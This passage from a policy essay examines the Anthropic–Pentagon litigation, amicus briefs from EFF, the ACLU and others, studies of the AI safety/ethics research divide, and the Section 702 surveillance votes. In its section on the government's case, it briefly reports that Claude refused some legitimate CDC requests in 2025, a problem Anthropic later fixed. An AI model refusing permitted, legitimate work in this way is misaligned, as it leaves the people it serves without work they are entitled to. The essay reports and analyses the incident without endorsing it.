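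Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within both the 2018 act and the Constitution. The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act's definition of a supply chain risk did not cover Anthropic.

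Neither dispute was over by late November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that the government had said it would appeal against Lin's August decision. Its earlier appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, because the appeals court for the western states had put it on hold until the Washington case ended.

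Lin's ruling cancelled the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those its contractors run.

### The government's case

The administration argued that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use weapons and software. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth said no supplier would ever have a veto over his department. On this view, Congress and the courts already decide which surveillance is legal, and a company that adds its own limits is making policy that voters can't change.

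A commander who relies on an AI system also needs to know that it will not refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation. The government pointed out that in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. But the incident shows that safeguards can unintentionally interrupt legitimate government work.

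*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), an article on a conservative legal site, presented the Washington ruling as support for Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also filed a brief for the government.

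These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but they hardly justify barring a contractor from using Claude in, say, its payroll department, or telling civilian agencies to stop using it. That may be partly why the government did better in Washington, where the case concerned Claude's place in the Pentagon's own supply chain.

### What the amicus briefs argued

EFF filed a joint brief for the July hearing with the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the libertarian Cato Institute, a technology industry group, and an association of First Amendment lawyers. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) made two arguments.

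FIRE, EFF and their allies argued, among other things, that Anthropic's design choices are speech. Its staff choose the data and principles that shape Claude's answers, much as editors choose what a newspaper prints. The groups argued that the government could not make Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards, just as it could not make a newspaper publish an article. For example, Claude might have a safeguard against searching social media for criticism of the government and identifying the anonymous people who wrote it. Removing that safeguard would change what Claude expresses.

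The other argument was about retaliation. Officials may not punish a company for what it says, even through an action that would be legal if taken for another reason. The officials had announced their reasons. Hegseth had complained about Anthropic's "ideological whims" and its "effective altruism", and said he wanted a "more patriotic" service.

The retaliation argument was the safer of the two. Lin found that the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of the technology for surveillance and weapons existed only in a contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The military was asking more for new terms than for new code, which weakens the comparison with a newspaper. Lin decided the case on retaliation and left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are protected speech.

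The ACLU and CDT filed a joint brief in Washington that focused on how AI tools applied to huge datasets can invade privacy, discourage people from speaking freely and help officials profile minorities. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU said privacy laws were "lagging decades behind" the government's ability to exploit people's data. The groups cited these harms to argue that Anthropic had spoken on a matter of public importance, so its speech deserved strong protection.

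EFF explained its first brief in March with the example of an AI system that links someone to a particular mosque because the person visited its website, follows it on social media and was nearby during services.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in both courts in their personal capacities. They argued that current AI was too unreliable for the uses Anthropic had refused, and that punishing the company would discourage open debate about risk. Their employers compete with Anthropic and might have gained its Pentagon business.

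Microsoft, former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and a union of government employees also filed in support of Anthropic. So did a group of investors that included Omidyar Network.

Organisations devoted mainly to existential risk do not seem to have taken part. None appears among the amici that Clearinghouse lists in the Washington case up to August, or in the early filings in San Francisco. The nearest equivalent was a brief from technology policy groups and writers, including Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast often covers AI risk. Clearinghouse also lists Marc Rotenberg among the people in the Washington case but does not indicate who he acted for.

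The AI risk groups may have had several reasons to stay out. Few of them employ litigators. A brief from a group that Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz supports might have looked like an attempt to protect that donor's investment in Anthropic. MIRI, which wants such companies to stop, had little reason to defend a leading developer's right to sell to the military.

### An alliance on one issue

EFF was careful to limit its support. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF welcomed Lin's decision but denied that Anthropic was "a morally unimpeachable company". EFF added that Anthropic, like other companies, might under some conditions let its products assist surveillance affecting people in the United States.

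EFF mainly objected to people's exposure to surveillance depending on "closed-door contract negotiations" between the military and an AI company. Hegseth had also objected to a private company making such decisions, but he wanted the Pentagon to decide within existing law, while EFF wanted Congress to write stricter law.

The dispute illustrates why EFF found contracts inadequate. If other suppliers accept the clause that Anthropic rejected, the Pentagon can carry out the same surveillance with their models. Anthropic could also change its mind under a new chief executive, or after losing enough business. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limit, Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude, so a breach might have gone undetected.

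The limit also protected only Americans. Anthropic allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the disputed terms did not rule out mass surveillance in other countries. Access Now and EDRi campaign for people the limit would not have covered.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet operate them reliably. Better models would weaken that objection and the worry about unintended data collection, but not the civil liberties case against mass surveillance.

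The free speech argument could later cause conflict between the two communities. If a model's safeguards are speech, a company might argue that the government can neither prohibit nor require them. FIRE, EFF and their allies cited a 2024 ruling against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated posts. An AI company might cite the same ruling to challenge the safety plans that SB 53 requires. That argument would follow from EFF's long-held view that code is speech, but it would threaten the binding rules that AI risk groups want. Courts might still uphold rules about dangerous conduct, such as a requirement to secure models against theft, while protecting a company's choice of which views its model expresses.

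### Surveillance legislation after the case

The ACLU and CDT called for legislation in their brief. They support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The bill would do much of what Anthropic's contract was meant to do, whichever company supplied the AI. It would not cover data that agencies collected themselves, including under Section 702, the law on foreign intelligence surveillance.

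EFF took its concerns about government AI to Congress in June 2026, while both cases were under way. Even if Congress banned the purchases, the secrecy that Matthew Guariglia criticised in his testimony would remain a problem, because someone whose data the Pentagon fed into an AI model would need to find out before they could sue. The people suing over NSA surveillance faced the same problem in *Clapper*.

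The case does not appear to have led AI risk organisations to join a campaign for the bill. The joint letter to the Senate in September, six months after the designation, did not cover surveillance. The two communities also do not seem to have shared staff or set up a joint fund because of the dispute. The dispute led to parallel briefs, which mostly connected digital rights groups with Anthropic and individual AI workers, not with existential risk organisations.

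The case may still have made cooperation easier. Digital rights lawyers have told two courts that an AI company's warnings about its own technology were reasonable, which several of their allies would have been reluctant to say in 2023. AI risk researchers have seen the government threaten a developer's business to make it remove limits on how its AI is used. If officials can do this to limits on surveillance, they could also do it to limits meant to prevent a loss of control, and a company that had promised not to release a dangerous model might have to choose between keeping that promise and staying in business.

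## How wide the gap is and what it cost in policy

The two communities mostly worked separately, but it is harder to say how wide the gap was and whether either lost anything as a result. Researchers have measured a related gap, between people who publish on AI safety and people who publish on AI ethics, but nobody seems to have done the same for campaign groups. The best evidence for those groups is who signed which letters and how close the votes were.

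### Two studies of research papers

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "loss of control", or at least one of 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not really about either subject, which left 6,442.

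Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety terms rather than ethics terms, so a paper that matched three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. About 45 per cent of the papers scored 1 (pure safety), 46 per cent scored 0 (pure ethics) and 9 per cent scored in between (mixed). They classified authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers.

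This study measured homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same camp. Among authors with at least two papers, that share was 83.1 per cent. About 47 per cent of pairs joined two safety researchers, 36 per cent joined two ethics researchers and 17 per cent joined one of each. If the same people had picked co-authors at random, only about half of the pairs would have been within one camp.

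The published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation excludes mixed authors, the 51 per cent of regular authors analysed who had used terms from both fields. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore describes how rarely authors who used only one field's terms wrote with authors who used only the other's. A single stray keyword was enough to classify someone as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of these chains. This is weak evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration exists because a few people have a great many co-authors, whatever they work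 on. The distance between researchers is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers contained. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measured how seriously the paper dealt with the other field's arguments, and integration measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which gave four modes:

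| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Ignores the other field or barely mentions it | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Places both fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses the disagreements and looks for shared problems | 59 |
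| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's view of the problem | 32 |

Most of the papers, 95.4 per cent, did not engage with the other side. Someone writing about noisy training data may have no reason to mention the other side, so the figure does not show that researchers refused to talk to each other. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.5 per cent of them were. The public quarrel of 2023 was therefore a poor guide to what researchers published.

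The counts for the three rare modes are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and agreement was modest until they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Neither study covers advocacy groups. EFF's lawyers write briefs and testimony, which do not appear in conference proceedings, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out funding and social ties. Their results may even be misleading about campaigners. None of their 59 bridging papers dealt with protecting AI systems against attack, yet Peter Eckersley and his EFF colleagues found more to discuss with AI risk researchers about computer security than about any other subject.

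### When separation has a cost

Two groups that want different things lose nothing by campaigning apart. A missed alliance costs something only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did both sides want the outcome?
2. Was one side absent from the other's campaign?
3. Could its help have changed the result?

The national security exemption in the EU AI Act probably passes the first two. Digital rights groups fought it, and AI risk groups had their own reason to dislike it, because it could let a dangerous government project escape the Act's checks. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society did not sign the last open letter to the negotiators. But national governments were determined to keep control of security, and adding two signatures to the 70 already on the letter would hardly have changed their position.

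It is unclear whether the gap contributed to the veto of California's SB 1047, because EFF and the ACLU apparently took no public side. Their support might have helped answer Governor Newsom's complaint about sensitive data, but the sponsors would probably have had to write a different bill, with protections for that data, to win it.

The two communities wanted different things from the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit. Rights groups wanted less time spent on remote dangers, while many AI risk researchers were pleased that a government had taken up their subject. Both could still have asked for more seats for civil society. Ministers controlled the guest list and could easily have added seats, so a request from the researchers whose concerns they had adopted might have worked. If so, digital rights groups lost some access, while AI risk researchers lost little.

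### The tied vote on Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder case, because a single vote would have changed the result in the House of Representatives. The law lets US intelligence agencies make American telephone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. The agencies select targets by e-mail address or telephone number, and had about 350,000 of them in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

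If a student in Ohio writes to an uncle in Istanbul who is a surveillance target, the agencies collect her messages without a warrant, along with the rest of his correspondence. An FBI agent can later search the collection for *her* address and read the results, also without a warrant. The agent would normally need a warrant to get the same messages from her e-mail provider in a criminal case. Privacy groups call this the backdoor search loophole.

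The law was due to expire in April 2024. On 12 April the House voted on an amendment by Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, that would have required a warrant for these searches. House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series II* (2024) lists exceptions for imminent threats to life, consent and known cyberattack signatures. The amendment failed in a 212–212 tie. Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024) reported that 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats voted for it.

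The House then renewed the law for two years by 273 votes to 147. It also agreed to what EPIC (2024) called a significant expansion of the kinds of business that must cooperate. Demand Progress was furious with Democrats who voted against the amendment and named two of them in the headline of its press release, *Lieu, Neguse, Other Dems Tank Tie Vote on Key Privacy Protection* (2024).

AI risk researchers who feared that AI would help a ruler make himself impossible to remove had good reason to want a warrant rule. It would put a judge between officials and citizens' messages, which mattered more once software could read all of them. Researchers persuaded by Nick Bostrom's argument about easy mass destruction might have preferred no new limit on the searches. The community had no common position in 2024, and it is unclear whether any AI risk group took part in the campaign.

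A tie is less informative about the third question than it looks, because almost any extra pressure might have produced one more vote. A church or trade union that stayed out was therefore as responsible as an AI safety group that did. The Biden administration, which was lobbying against the amendment, could also have looked for another vote. A week later, the Senate rejected a narrower warrant amendment by 42 votes to 50.

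The numbers in this example are invented. If AI risk groups had lobbied five wavering members, with a 2 per cent chance of persuading each, they would have had just under a 10 per cent chance of winning at least one vote. If the Senate and the president then had a one in four chance of accepting the amendment, the groups' chance of changing the law was about 2.4 per cent. That is low, but a few meetings would have taken few resources, and the searches affected thousands of people a year. At most, the 2024 vote shows a small missed chance, and only for those AI risk researchers who wanted the rule.

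### Section 702 in 2026

When Section 702 of FISA came up again, some AI risk groups did join in. On 19 March 2026, 133 organisations wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Common Dreams reported that Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight had brought them together. The Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), alongside the ACLU, EPIC, Access Now and Fight for the Future.

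The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was an important part of the signatories' case. They warned that the Defense Department was "a mere contract dispute away" from using AI to make its data purchases far more invasive. They asked Congress not to renew Section 702 until it closed the data broker loophole, as the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would do. They did not ask for the warrant rule on which the vote had tied in 2024.

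Americans for Responsible Innovation went further and joined EPIC, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Brennan Center and others in asking for both reforms, according to Rocco's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*.

Three of the 133 groups, about 2 per cent, were AI safety groups, and signing a letter takes little effort. Still, they joined a digital rights organisation's campaign and supported a demand that privacy lawyers had made for years. The September letter to the Senate, by contrast, was mostly about the AI risk community's own subject.

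In April the House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702. According to EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026), House leaders had always allowed floor votes on reforms in the past but allowed none this time. The bill stalled, and Congress extended the law for 45 days instead. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and a loyal supporter, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Even Democrats who had defended Section 702 for years then opposed renewing it under him.

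Seven Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate to block an extension in a procedural vote (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of the programme, said that giving Pulte these powers was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old" (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

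The law lapsed the next day. EFF had argued that a lapse was better than a renewal without a warrant rule, but the lapse has changed little in practice. A secret court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can probably continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

Pulte's appointment explains the June votes much better than the March letter does. Democratic leaders offered to resume negotiations if Trump withdrew the appointment, which means many of their members objected to Pulte having the power but would have let someone else keep it. Nineteen House Republicans also voted no, and at least one of them, Thomas Massie, cited privacy, a concern he had raised long before any AI safety group signed a letter.

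The reformers' prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters of the old law hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new members arrived. Himes warned that "a very different 702" would emerge next year if they failed. Senator Ron Wyden, who has worked for surveillance reform for years, told Sledge (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026) that he had never felt so close to achieving it. EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to using the defence bill, and Congress had still not decided in late November.

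Supporters of the Chip Security Act were relying on the same defence bill. A long fight over Section 702 could therefore delay the AI chip tracking that many AI safety advocates want. Neither side planned this conflict, but groups that rarely talk to each other may not notice such a problem until late.

### Reasons to stay apart

Separate coalitions can reach different lawmakers. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate and has long defended Section 702. If an AI safety group publicly attacked surveillance law, he might be less willing to discuss chip policy with it. EFF has no such relationship to protect, so it can criticise him freely.

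Another reason is that a privacy campaign known for its effective altruist backers might lose some votes in each party, and surveillance reform needs votes from both, as it did in 2024. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, repeats a former Biden official's remark that Silicon Valley places effective altruists close to Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

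In September 2025, the AI policy writer Leicht made a fuller case against broadening AI safety advocacy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He was arguing against a mass movement, but several of his arguments also apply to an alliance with digital rights groups.

Leicht first argues that AI changes so fast that useful rules go out of date. A movement built around, say, a limit on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would now be defending an unworkable demand. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but people who marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which tells them when to move on from seat belts to speed limits, but campaigners against extinction risk have no comparable way to measure progress.

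Leicht therefore expects a broad movement to drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as bias, the environment and dislike of large companies. He calls this capture, but many digital rights groups would see it as progress, since several of those causes belong to them or their allies. This is an obstacle to a merger because each side could reasonably fear that the other would decide which causes the movement works on.

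Leicht also worries about guilt by association. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In a large coalition, dozens of organisations might have had to explain a remark like that.

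His last argument is that organised campaigning can make real public concern look fake. In his account, senators voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws because they believed ordinary people opposed it. If wealthy AI safety donors had visibly built that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it.

The vote only partly supports Leicht's view. Demand Progress had deliberately organised opposition to the ban, but senators also heard the same request from state officials in both parties, who were plainly independent of it. This supports coordination between independent groups, which is close to what Leicht recommends. He wants more organisations like Encode, each speaking for particular people on a particular issue. In a reply to a critic, *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, he added that he had nothing against democratic engagement and objected only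 to building it strategically.

Others think that narrow groups will not be enough. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group, while surveillance and cyberattacks ranked relatively high. On those figures, the AI risk community needs an alliance more than its potential partners do.

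The record of insider work is also mixed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with the British AI Security Institute, parts of the EU AI Act, and President Biden's executive order on AI. Few voters had heard of the order, so few defended it when Trump cancelled it. But critics of a broad alliance also have a practical objection. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, said that passionate people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm it, and gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* disagrees with this attitude, arguing that correcting people about data centres loses AI safety more goodwill than the accuracy is worth.

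In an alliance between AI risk and digital rights groups, EFF could offer experienced litigators and a reputation among privacy-minded lawmakers in both parties that no AI safety group has had time to earn. AI risk groups could offer money and technical knowledge of frontier models. The alliance would not supply a mass movement, because even EFF's membership is too small for that.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

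In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its long-term dangers could support the same policies without merging or settling their deeper dispute. They called this an "incompletely theorised agreement", a term they borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had used it for judges who agree on how to decide a case but disagree about the principles behind the decision.

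The March 2026 letter looks like an agreement of this kind. A privacy lawyer can support a ban on warrantless data purchases because the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. A researcher who studies AI-enabled coups can support it because a would-be dictator could use the same data to identify opponents. The letter mentions only civil liberties, so the second reason is a guess at what some AI safety signatories had in mind. They could sign without stating that reason or getting the ACLU to accept it.

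This works best when the policy is simple and the request is specific. It is harder when the policy needs exceptions, because the reasons the groups set aside determine which exceptions each wants. The Biggs amendment allowed searches without a warrant when lives were in imminent danger. Suppose a later bill let officials buy laboratory supply records without a warrant to look for people who might be making a biological weapon. Some AI risk researchers would consider that exception the most valuable part of the bill. EFF would probably ask why the officials could not go to a judge.
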